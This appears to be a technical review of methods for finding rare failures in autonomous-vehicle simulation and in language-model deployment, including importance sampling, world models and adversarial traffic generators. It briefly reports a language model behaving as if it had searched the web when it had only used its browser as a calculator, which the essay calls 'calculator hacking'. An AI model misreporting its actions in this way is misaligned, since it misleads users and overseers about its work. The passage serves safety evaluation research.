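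This works only if the test can produce every failure that can happen naturally, engineers can calculate p and q for each run, and the weights don't vary too much. For example, a single crash without a cut-in would have a weight of 0.9999 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, so it would add more than 200 times as much to the estimate as the other five crashes together.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied the method to motorway traffic. They used recorded driving to estimate how often drivers choose each of 33 manoeuvres in a given situation. Every second, their program multiplies the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that it leads to a crash with the tested car, then adds up the results for each vehicle. It makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the vehicle with the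 highest total, while all the others drive naturally. The program intervened in fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car and needed roughly 500 to 6,000 times fewer tests than testing in natural traffic.

Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when to intervene. (In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from rewards.) The method works as follows:

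1. Simulated cars drive as in recorded traffic.
2. At each moment, the program estimates whether a crash could follow within about a second. It drops all other moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together, which answers the curse of rarity. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the moments.
3. The network gets no reward for a safe run and a penalty for a crash, which grows with the weight of the crash. It can reduce the penalty by making the naturally likelier crashes more frequent in the test, since this shrinks their weights.
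4. A separate, fixed policy collects the training data. When the network collected its own, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.
5. In the actual test, the program multiplies each crash by its weight.

On a two-lane motorway, with 400 metres of driving per test, measuring the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests with natural traffic and 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. At a roundabout in Germany, the number of tests fell by a similar factor, from 8.9 million to 3,760. Overall, the reduction ranged from a thousand to a hundred thousand times. These figures leave out the effort of training the network.

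Feng and colleagues call the results "unbiased", by which they mean that the results agree on average with the simulated natural traffic. Their agreement with real traffic depends on how well the simulated drivers match real ones. Even the agreement with simulated traffic is poorly tested for the rarer crash types, because at the reported rates the 234 million natural tests contained only about 37 crashes, compared with about 10,000 in the trained traffic.

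Some of the same researchers worked on the traffic model itself. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), Yan, Zou and colleagues trained simulated drivers to interact in ways that reproduce the statistics of dangerous events. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extended dense reinforcement learning to adaptive tests. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (2026), Qian, Xu and colleagues select test cases from a large study of real driving instead of simulated behaviour, so that the selection is both representative and rich in high-risk situations.

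### Why interaction makes the weights unreliable

In an interactive run, the weight is a product over every decision by every simulated party:

weight = Π p(decision | situation) ÷ q(decision | situation).

Five road users who each decide once a second make 50 decisions in ten seconds. If the traffic model gets each natural probability wrong by 5% in the same direction, the estimated probability of the whole sequence is wrong by a factor of

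1.05^50 ≈ 11.

There is good reason to expect the errors to be in the same direction. A driver in a hurry is usually in a hurry for the whole ten seconds, and a model that treats each second independently will underestimate the probability of each pushy decision that driver makes. If the errors were in random directions, they would mostly cancel and leave a typical error of a factor of about 1.4.

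The weights also become more uneven. Suppose each altered decision has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average weight is 1, as it should be, and the average squared weight is 1.25. Over 50 decisions, the average squared weight grows to 1.25^50, or about 70,000, so a few runs with enormous weights dominate the result. Liu and Feng say this exponential growth is why most such tests cover only short scenes with few road users.

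Altering very few decisions keeps the weights under control, but it doesn't reduce the factor of 11, because the unaltered decisions come from the same traffic model. It also limits which situations become more frequent. The 2021 method can make two cars cut in one after the other, but it alters at most one vehicle at any moment. If a failure requires three drivers to do something unusual at the same time, two of them have to do it by chance. Feng and colleagues justified the limit by noting that 91.5% of fatal injuries in US crashes in 2018 involved one or two vehicles. The limit is reasonable for ordinary crashes, but it doesn't help with traffic jams among robotaxis.

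Tests with simulated customers face a more basic obstacle, which is that p is unknown. A language model that plays a customer can supply the probability of each of its replies, which gives q, but nobody knows the probability that a real customer would write exactly those words.

### Forecasting from failures that nearly happened

Importance sampling needs a model of natural behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoid needing one by assuming that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and differ only in number. They then estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request every time in a small test and still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering it.

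For each query, they convert the elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores often increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−4, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter in absolute value, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further factor of ten, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The forecast is then 0.6% for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 2% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

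Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over up to three orders of magnitude. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecast. The straight-line forecast is useful for deciding whether a behaviour deserves attention before release, but it is much too rough for a safety guarantee.

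Jones and colleagues tested single queries and multiple-choice questions, not episodes with several parties, but the mathematics would extend to such episodes. Engineers could treat a starting scene as the query, run the whole episode from it many times, and use the share of runs that fail as the elicitation probability. This would take much more compute, because in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues could read the probability directly from the model in a single pass. The smaller experiment that needed repeated sampling required at least a million answers, 100 or more for each of 10,000 queries. With multi-party episodes, each answer would be a complete simulation.

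A more serious worry is that interactive failures may not grow smoothly. Delays at a help desk, for example, stay short until requests arrive faster than the staff can clear them, and then rise sharply. A line fitted to tests below that point could miss the jump. Engineers must also name the behaviour in advance, so the forecast cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Holding out real incidents

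Engineers could freeze a generator, collect real incidents that nobody used to build it, and see whether it produces them. They would have to limit the number of runs, because a generator with enough randomness eventually produces almost anything, and decide beforehand what counts as a match. For the San Francisco power cut, a simulation that produces a dark traffic light without the queue of requests should not count.

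Even if a generator reproduces 20 out of 20 incidents, it could miss up to about 15% of incidents of that kind (the 95% upper bound from the rule of three). Published incidents are also not a random sample, since dramatic ones are more likely to reach the news.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI that comes close to such a test. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. In real use, GPT-5.1 had sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The audit of simulated conversations would have found this "calculator hacking" before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only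 one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the test.

Predicting how often calculator hacking would occur was harder. For the later GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most forecasts for other behaviours were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The researchers trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that responded differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A sample of this kind is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

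The method also stops after one reply, so the user never responds to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But the graders judged only the final reply in each conversation, so they may have missed failures that build up over several exchanges.

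## Generated rare objects, weather and road conditions

A low missing mass means little for situations the generator cannot produce. This limit matters less and less for unusual objects, weather and road conditions, because engineers can now describe what they want and have a neural network generate it. In February 2026 Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which can simulate a taxi encountering a flood, a fire or an elephant.

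### From a prompt to sensor data

Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model generates 24 frames a second. Each frame depends on the text prompt, the earlier frames and the user's latest action, so turning left reveals a different street from turning right. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, so it can generate things that no Waymo car has recorded. Waymo then trained it further to produce data like that from its cars' cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

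Waymo has described its network only in outline, but *M4World* (2026) documents a driving world model with similar inputs and outputs. Let x be a recorded clip in compressed form and ε random noise of the same size. During training, the program picks a number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t) × ε + t × x.

The network receives this mixture, t and the controls, and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the clip. For example, if one value is 0.8 in the clip and −0.2 in the noise, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.3 and the direction is 1.0. Adding the remaining half of the direction gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.8, the value in the clip. To generate a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted directions in several steps. Lidar data form an extra image in which each pixel is a distance.

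For longer scenes, a faster version of the network continues from frames it has generated itself, so small errors can build up. The researchers therefore also trained it on its own output, up to a minute at a time.

The controls include the weather, a map, the tested car's movements, and a description of each nearby object with a box marking its position at every moment. The engineers or another program therefore set where a truck drives, and the network generates its appearance.

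The Waymo World Model has three controls:

- Driving actions set the tested car's movements.
- Scene layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- Text sets the time of day and the weather, or describes an entire scene.

Engineers can also start from an ordinary video, such as dashcam footage from Norway or Death Valley. The model converts it into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there. Waymo considers this the most realistic method because the scene comes from real footage.

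### Sorting Waymo's examples

Waymo published 14 clips of rare scenes, which the table classifies by their captions. A scene counts as mutual response if two parties respond to each other, whether or not one of them is the Waymo car. It counts as one party's behaviour if it is rare because of what one other road user does. The rest count as static elements.

| Kind | Scenes | Number |
|---|---|---|
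| Static element | Snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, snow in a tropical city, a tornado, a flood, a fire, an elephant, a longhorn, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, a car-sized tumbleweed, a vehicle with furniture balanced on top, a broken-down truck blocking the road | 12 |
| One other party's behaviour | A reckless driver going off the road, a vehicle ahead driving into tree branches | 2 |
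| Mutual response | None | 0 |

Some of these choices are debatable. The tornado and the tumbleweed move, but they don't respond to the car. The three animals and the costumed pedestrian could respond, although the captions mention only an encounter. Moving the animals and the pedestrian to the second row would change the counts to 8, 6 and 0.

Waymo also published a clip of a car driving the wrong way and four longer clips, of an SUV making a U-turn, motorcyclists, a busy neighbourhood and fast traffic around a stopped vehicle. These may well contain mutual responses, but their captions don't describe any. The clearest example is in the text, where Waymo mentions "negotiating passage in a narrow lane" as a reason for wanting longer simulations.

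The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The showcase clips don't measure what the model can do, because companies choose clips that look impressive, and an elephant is more striking than two drivers who can't decide who should go first. A coverage report would need separate counts of requested, generated and valid scenes, like those Cui and colleagues keep.

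### Changing what the car did

Waymo's first two controls bear on interaction. Driving actions let engineers change what the Waymo car did on a recorded trip, for example to find out whether it could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recorded images break down visually when the new route strays too far from the original. Waymo reports that its model stays realistic and consistent, which would be a real improvement in what the simulated car sees.

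The simulation's accuracy also depends on how realistically the other driver reacts. Suppose a Waymo car yielded to a van in a narrow street, and engineers rerun the scene in simulation with the car going first. The recording doesn't show what the van's driver would have done. If the engineers prescribe the van's path, they decide the outcome themselves. If the model generates the van's reaction, it does so from patterns in its training data, and Waymo's announcement includes no comparison with real drivers.

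Google DeepMind's Parker-Holder and Fruchter list "complex interactions between multiple independent agents" among the things Genie 3 cannot yet model accurately. Its successor, Genie 4, appeared in October 2026. Its developers call the simulation of people its "most dramatic leap" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*). In Genie 4, a Gemini model watches the scene and adapts its plan when the user intervenes. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page still lists interactions among several agents as an open research problem. Waymo's extra training on driving may have made its model better at simulating traffic than general models, but there is no public evidence either way.

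Engineers can also search a world model for rare events instead of waiting for them. *StressDream* (2026) adjusts the initial noise step by step while a vision-language model guides the adjustments towards the requested event. In a trial with five examples, including a crossing pedestrian and a collision, the result after 20 steps matched the request better than the best of 40 random attempts. The trial shows that the model can produce such events, but not that real pedestrians behave that way.

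### Why static elements are easier

Snow doesn't make decisions, so a simulator doesn't need to predict how it will respond if the car brakes. Engineers can also add static objects, such as a sofa, to a recorded scene without redesigning it. This works best when no other road users are near the object. Replayed cars follow their recorded paths and may drive straight through it, in which case engineers need a model of how drivers would react.

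Static elements are also easier to check, because engineers can compare a generated snowy road with recordings of real ones. *M4World* automates part of this with a vision-language model that answers yes-or-no questions about ordinary test scenes. The generated weather matched the request in 76.6% of cases, compared with 76.7% for real videos. Generated objects matched their written descriptions in 59.1% of cases, compared with 75.4% for real videos. The model makes mistakes, since it rejected about a quarter of the real objects, but the comparison suggests that weather is easier to generate than specific objects.

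The usual quality scores are less informative about rare scenes. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) includes pictures of tigers and horses on the road, but its reported scores compare the overall statistics of generated and real video on nuScenes, a standard collection of driving recordings that probably has no tigers. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) adds two scenes meant to test cause and effect, but these are also selected examples.

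A generated scene can look realistic and still be wrong in ways that affect driving. The danger of a flooded street depends on the water's depth and its effect on the brakes and motor, which a camera image can't establish. Still water can also reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, so a real lidar may record nothing where the camera shows a flood. Waymo's model has to transfer what it learned from flat video to lidar, and Waymo has no lidar recordings of its own to compare with the result for things its fleet has never encountered. In *M4World*, a standard method for making the output follow its controls more closely also introduced errors. It tended to oversaturate the images, and the same effect shifted the distances in the lidar data.

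Some simulated objects should also move. Precariously balanced furniture may fall off a vehicle at the next bend, and an elephant may walk towards the car or move away when the car sounds its horn. If the simulated elephant only stands still, the simulation is a useful test of whether the car recognises elephants, but it doesn't test how the car drives near one.

### Rare situations recorded on the road

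Generated objects and behaviour can be compared with real recordings. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 segments of rare driving that Waymo released for research. In a case study, automatic rules selected 6,888 miles from about 6.4 million, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of the selection, or about one in 3,000 of the original miles.

Seven of the eleven categories mainly concern other road users or manoeuvres around them: intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, special vehicles such as ambulances, and manoeuvres on single-lane and on multi-lane roads. One criterion covers pedestrians who perform "unsafe maneuvers specific to the autonomous vehicle", presumably people who behave differently because nobody is at the wheel. Animals, debris, floods and roadside fires share a single category, which is one of the three largest. Another category covers construction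 zones, including people directing traffic. Flooded roads and construction zones have both led to recalls of self-driving cars. The last two categories are one for hand-picked scenes and one for everything else.

Waymo's showcase differs sharply from the dataset, although it was meant to display things the fleet hadn't met. NVIDIA's scenes are closer to the dataset. *Cosmos 3* (2026) argues that ordinary driving video contains too few safety-critical interactions, and describes a synthetic dataset to fill the gap. Three of its five scenario groups involve other road users' behaviour: emergency vehicles, cut-ins and pedestrians on unusual paths. A language model turns a prompt into a scene for a conventional simulator, which runs fixed variations of it.

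Recorded segments show real behaviour, but as in log replay, nobody in them responds to the tested system. Xu and colleagues score a driving model by comparing its planned path over the next five seconds with three paths that experts have rated.

### Whether generated scenes help with real ones

Engineers can also combine the two, by starting from a real event and generating only what the camera missed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, do this because many rare events exist only as video from a single front camera, while driving models usually need several views. Their program works as follows:

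1. It estimates the car's path from the video and smooths out the jitter.
2. It estimates the distance to each point in the picture and works out where that point would appear to the side cameras.
3. For the rear cameras it uses earlier frames, because the car has since driven past what was in front of it.
4. A video model fills in everything the front camera never saw. It generates one view after another, so that neighbouring views fit together.

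They then trained Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, on different data and tested it in closed-loop simulations reconstructed from real rare events:

| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Ordinary driving | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary driving and rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Ordinary driving and rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |

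Ordinary driving data alone accounts for about 85% of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise, so the fairer comparison is from 0.716 to 0.748. That gain is modest, but it is two thirds of what real side views achieved, which is a good result for generated ones. The fall in collisions is weaker evidence. The researchers used 53 events, but 11.1% is two in 18 and doesn't match any whole number out of 53, so the average was probably calculated from fewer events and includes only a handful of crashes.

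Adding converted clips from Waymo's dataset made the model better with cyclists, work zones and uncommon vehicles, but worse at complex intersections, where its score fell from 0.747 to 0.699. The score fell by about as much with real side views, so the generated images were not the cause. Liu and colleagues point instead to the content of the clips. NVIDIA's rare clips included 62 scenes of a police officer or worker directing traffic. The Waymo clips included none, and generating more camera views cannot add an officer who was not in the original video.

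*M4World* reports a much larger effect for a single rare object, a truck carrying so many trees that it hardly looks like a truck from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving contained fewer than five clips of such trucks. The researchers adapted their generator to these clips, produced 500 new ones and added them to 50,000 real clips for training an object detector. The share of tree-hauling trucks the detector found in a test set rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary objects hardly changed.

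This is strong evidence that generated clips can fix a known gap in recognition, but it is less clear how far the improvement extends to new trucks. Because so few clips were available, the 99 marked boxes in the test set may show only a few different trucks, possibly the same ones the generator learned from. Repetition alone might also explain part of the gain, which could be tested by training a detector on the few real clips many times over.

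Both experiments measure whether generated data improve a system, but evaluators also need to know whether a failure in a generated scene predicts a failure in the corresponding real one. They could test this by generating a counterpart for each of 100 recorded rare scenes. Suppose the car fails in 20 of the recorded scenes and 20 of the generated ones. The failure rates match, but if the car fails in both versions of only four scenes, that is the overlap expected by chance, and the generated scenes would not help identify which real ones are dangerous.

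## Searching driving simulators for rare behaviour among several road users

A realistic picture of a street does not determine how the people in it will move. Engineers have four main ways to produce dangerous movements in a simulator. A program can search for paths that end in a crash, or it can copy movements from recorded crashes. A language model can choose the kind of danger to search for, or it can control the road users itself. All four methods produce many dangerous situations, but in most of these situations one simulated car endangers the tested car while the other road users behave much as before.

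### Searching for paths that end in a crash

*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) gives a short history of such searches. STRIVE, a program from 2022, uses a neural network trained on recorded driving to turn a short list of numbers into paths for the cars in a scene. It adjusts the numbers step by step until one of the cars collides with the tested car. CAT, from 2023, chooses among candidate paths and uses the chosen ones to train the tested car. In all programs of this kind, rewarding only crashes tends to produce unrealistic driving, while requiring realism tends to reduce the number of crashes found.

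Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, turn this conflict into a dial. Their program, SAGE, changes the path of one simulated car, the attacker. It gives each candidate path the score

w × A − (1 − w) × P,

where A measures how strongly the path threatens the tested car, P is a penalty for unnatural driving, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Paths that leave the road or cross a solid line don't enter this trade-off, because SAGE learns to rank them below every path that respects the map.

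An invented example shows what the weight does. A van beside the tested car has three candidate paths:

| Path | A | P | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut in | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Swerve across at full speed | 5 | 6 | −6 | −0.5 | 5 |

The van stays in its lane when the weight w is 0 and swerves when it is 1. It cuts in only when w is between 1/3 and 5/8, for example at 0.5. The candidates are the same each time, so the weight alone determines which situation the engineers see.

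SAGE doesn't need new training for each weight. Nie and colleagues train two versions of a traffic model, one that leans towards threatening paths and one that leans towards natural ones, and then average the parameters of the two in any proportion. They tested the program in scenes from a Waymo dataset, with one tested car that replays its recorded path and another that learned to drive by trial and error and can react:

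| Generator | Crashes if the tested car replays | Crashes if the tested car reacts | Penalty for unnatural behaviour (replay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, w = 0 | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 |
| SAGE, w = 0.5 | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 |
| SAGE, w = 1 | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 |

At full weight, SAGE causes almost as many crashes with the reacting car as CAT does, and its penalty is about a sixth as large. This is progress, although SAGE is trained with a penalty of this kind and CAT isn't. But CAT's attackers are slightly closer to recorded traffic in their overall distribution of speeds and accelerations.

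The difference between the two crash columns matters more for testing. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 triples the crash rate with the replaying car but adds only 2.5 percentage points with the reacting car. Most of the moderate attacks therefore probably succeed only because the replaying car can't brake.

### How many parties take part

SAGE has one attacker, and *CounterScene* (2026) argues that this is an advantage. Its program looks for the one vehicle whose caution keeps the scene safe, removes that caution, and leaves the other vehicles alone so that they still drive realistically. At 8 to 10 seconds into a scene, it reached a collision rate of 22.7%, compared with 15.3% for STRIVE, which disturbs the whole scene. This is a sensible way to test how a car copes with one careless driver, but it can't find a failure that needs three people to be slightly careless at once.

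*KG-ASG* (2026) involves more vehicles. It first selects a type of collision to aim for, then gives one vehicle the main role and others supporting roles. For example, one car might brake in front of the tested car while another blocks the next lane. Real drivers hardly ever coordinate against a car in this way, although they may end up in the same positions by accident.

*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) works backwards from the moment of impact, generating movements that could have led to it. It does this because programs such as CAT can only find crashes that the recorded scene makes possible. Working backwards gave more variety in where and how the cars collided. The method still fixes in advance which two cars collide, so it can't produce an outcome the engineers didn't expect.

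All of these programs create danger by using an objective that steers one or more cars towards the tested car. EVITA puts several self-driving cars on one road and needs no attacking car, but all the cars in it are robotaxis.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Critics object that many adversarial crashes are unavoidable. A car that travels at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 15 metres to stop, so however well it drives, it will hit a parked car that pulls out 10 metres ahead and blocks the road. If the parked car pulls out 40 metres ahead, a tested car that takes a full second to react can still stop with 10 metres to spare, so a crash is evidence of bad driving.

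Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, build this distinction into the search. Every half second, their program chooses the attacker's next movement as follows:

1. A traffic model assigns a probability to each of 63 × 63 = 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning.
2. The program keeps the 20 most likely ones, so that the attacker drives roughly as people do.
3. A second network estimates whether each of these leaves the tested car a way out.
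4. Among those that do, the program picks the one that brings the attacker closest to the tested car. If none does, it picks the one that comes nearest to restoring a way out.

The third step uses the quantity

V(s) = min over all ways of driving of (max over time of h),

where h is −1 while the two cars keep a safe distance and 16 when they don't. If at least one way of driving keeps the distance throughout, V is −1 and the situation is solvable. If every way of driving fails at some moment, V is 16. The network can only approximate V, because nobody can try every way of driving.

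Cui and colleagues then ran each scenario twice. In the first run, the tested car replayed its recorded path, to see whether the attack would cause a crash. In the second, a planner that could react drove the car, to see whether it could get through. In 1,000 scenes from Waymo's data, 76.1% of the attacks hit the replaying car, and the planner solved 86.5% of the scenarios. Without the solvability check, 82.7% of the attacks hit, but the planner solved only 52.7% of the scenarios. The check therefore removed many unsolvable scenarios while lowering the hit rate by only 6.6 percentage points.

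The solution rate needs careful interpretation because it depends on a single planner, which also supplied some of the training data for the solvability network. The rate also counts scenarios that were never dangerous as solved, and a scenario the planner fails to solve may still be solvable. A rival program, Adv-BMT, hit the replaying car in 91.5% of cases, but the planner solved only 32.4%. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of Adv-BMT's crashes are unavoidable, but some may instead be failures of the planner, which a test should find. Using several different planners would help separate the two, since a scenario is solvable if any of them solves it.

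The limit to likely movements answers the other half of the objection, that the attackers are implausible. It also works like SAGE's weight:

| Movements the attacker may choose from | Attacks that hit the replaying car | Scenarios the planner solves | Distance from recorded speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most likely | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 most likely | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 most likely | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
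| 100 most likely | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

Twenty is clearly the best of these four settings, but the hits almost quadruple between 10 and 20. The number of dangerous situations found in a recorded scene therefore depends heavily on a setting that the engineers choose.

Limiting the attacker to plausible movements at each step also doesn't make the whole path plausible. Suppose the attacker always chooses a movement that is a fifth as likely as the usual one. After ten choices, or five seconds, the path is almost ten million (5^10) times less likely than the usual path, so hardly anyone would follow it, even though each movement looks human on its own.

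### Copying how real crashes happen

Comparing simulated crashes with records of real ones is a stricter test of plausibility. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of realism. A single crash is realistic if it unfolds as real crashes do, with a driver forming an intention, noticing the danger, braking or swerving, and still hitting the other car. A set of crashes is realistic if it contains rear-end, lane-change, intersection and other types of crash in the right proportions.

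A generator can simulate believable driving without producing a realistic mix of situations, and the reverse. It may produce 1,000 believable cut-ins and nothing else, or it may produce the right share of every crash type but have all the drivers accelerate into the tested car. In STRIVE and LD-scene, a newer program that uses a language model, the attacking drivers mostly accelerate before impact, while drivers in real crashes brake.

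Peng and colleagues' program, CrashSim, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o looks at a recorded scene from above and names one vehicle that could plausibly come into conflict with the tested car, and what it might do. Its instructions include US statistics on crash types.
2. The program searches a small library of reconstructed crashes and near-crashes for a similar case.
3. It takes six seconds of movement from that case, as a series of distances and changes of direction, and applies them to the chosen vehicle from its current position.
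4. A generative model produces paths for all the surrounding vehicles. The program pulls the chosen vehicle towards the copied movement, the copied timing of the driver's reactions, and a collision. It only keeps the others on the road and out of unintended crashes.

The emergency response took up 32% of the process in the real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and only 12% in those generated without the library. Peng and colleagues compare the mix of crash types using the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and generated shares. CrashSim's distance for five broad categories was 0.093, so about 9% of its crashes would have to change category to match the real mix. Without GPT-4o's reading of the scene, the distance was 0.281.

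These comparisons show that the library mainly improves the run-up to the crash and GPT-4o mainly improves the mix of crash types. They are weaker evidence that CrashSim is better than STRIVE and LD-scene, because CrashSim directly optimises the timing of the stages that the evaluation measures, and its instructions contain the crash statistics. Lane-change crashes are also too common in CrashSim's output because the recordings that supply its scenes contain many cars in adjacent lanes.

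nuCrash, a set of over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes built with CrashSim, is good at telling planners apart. Among the five planners tested, the gap between the best and worst scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.58 in nuCrash and 0.08 in ordinary recorded scenes.

It is less suitable for studying mutual responses. There is again one attacker, and the tested car followed its recorded path while Peng and colleagues generated the scenarios. They then used the same fixed scenarios for all five planners. As in log replay, the attacker's emergency braking is thus a reaction to where the car was in the recording, even if the planner has driven it somewhere else. The researchers list more reactive traffic as future work.

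A realistic mix of crash types may show that one crash in four should be a rear-end crash, but it still doesn't show how many miles pass between crashes. The statistics behind it also come from human drivers, and self-driving cars may well have a different mix.

In Lu, Wang and colleagues' *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2025), the other vehicles can keep reacting because a traffic model repeatedly predicts their movements from the latest positions. At each step, the program describes the tested car and a nearby vehicle by seven numbers, such as their relative position and speeds, and compares these with typical patterns for a chosen type of crash. If a pair comes close enough to a pattern, the program makes up to 30 tiny changes to the traffic model's parameters, each moving the predicted positions closer to that pattern.

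Despite the paper's title, Lu and colleagues generated the crash data for their experiments instead of using recorded crashes. For a motorway, they combined the positions of real cars from different moments, so that cars that never met would collide. For an intersection, they ran a traffic model until it produced crashes. The experiments therefore test whether the method can reproduce a given crash pattern, but not whether those patterns match real accidents.

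The comparison program always chose the most dangerous of the traffic model's own predictions. In 1,000 motorway runs for each type of crash, the share with the requested crash rose from 1.2% to 14.7% for sideswipes on the left and from 0.7% to 11.0% for those on the right. For frontal crashes it fell from 1.6% to 0.6%, so the control works only for some types. At the intersection, all three types became more common, but none occurred in more than 6% of runs.

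One of the published examples comes close to a rare interactive situation. At the intersection, a car swerves left to avoid another car merging in front of it, just as the tested car drifts slightly to the right, and the swerving car and the tested car touch. Each movement is ordinary, and the crash would not have happened without all three cars. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of their crashes involved a third road user in this way, which would be the most useful number for judging how well the method finds interactive situations.

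### Letting a language model choose the danger

Engineers can also leave the aim of the search to a language model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Risk*, start with a traffic model like STRIVE's and search for paths with the lowest value of

L = w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2 + … + w_n L_n.

Each term L_i gets smaller as the scene acquires some property, such as sharper steering or a shorter distance between the front of one car and the rear of another. The language model reads a description of the scene, identifies which vehicles could come into conflict and sets the weights. In a car park with four slow cars, for example, it raised one car's speed by 2 metres a second, so that that car cut in front of the tested car.

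Wang and colleagues report "long-tail event coverage", the share of generated scenarios that pass three thresholds for danger, such as less than about 1.5 seconds to a collision. Unlike the share of bins filled, this measure ignores variety, so a hundred copies of one cut-in that passed the thresholds would score 100%. The traffic model alone scored 17.0%, random changes to its output 21.6%, and the language model 22.8%. The study ran 120 simulation trials in total, so the language model's lead over random changes is probably no more than one or two scenarios. The language model also kept the scenes slightly more realistic (52.3% compared with 50.0% on the paper's own scale).

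The collision rate hardly changed either, at 97.1% with the language model and 96.2% in the "relatively safe" comparison scenarios. When nearly every scenario ends in a crash, the collision rate can't show which are harder. The average distance between the cars fell from 3 metres to 30 centimetres, but the average time gap to the car ahead rose from 1.7 to 3.8 seconds, when it should be shorter in a more dangerous scene.

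The language model may have more influence on the kind of danger, since aggressive cut-ins rose from 21.0% to 35.9% of the scenarios. But these percentages would fit counts of 4 out of 19 and 14 out of 39, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The published examples often involve several moving vehicles, such as two cars that turn left while a third accelerates from the right, but the traffic model produces their interaction. The language model only sets the strength of the search and doesn't simulate any driver's reasoning.

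### Road users who follow instructions

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, give language models the roles of road users. They began with about 80 unusual situations from their annotators' driving experience and dropped those that depend mainly on appearance, such as snow and potholes. They placed the remaining 50-plus types of scenario in recorded nuPlan scenes to make over 230 scenarios. The main text says each scenario has between one and eight instructed road users, but the appendix gives a maximum of five. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses against a red light and others follow. In another, two drivers stand talking in the road after a minor crash, and in a third, tourists crowd around a bus to take photographs.

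Every two seconds, each language model receives

- its instructions, which describe who it is and what it wants,
- a description and a picture of its surroundings,
- the result of its last action, and
- its earlier messages.

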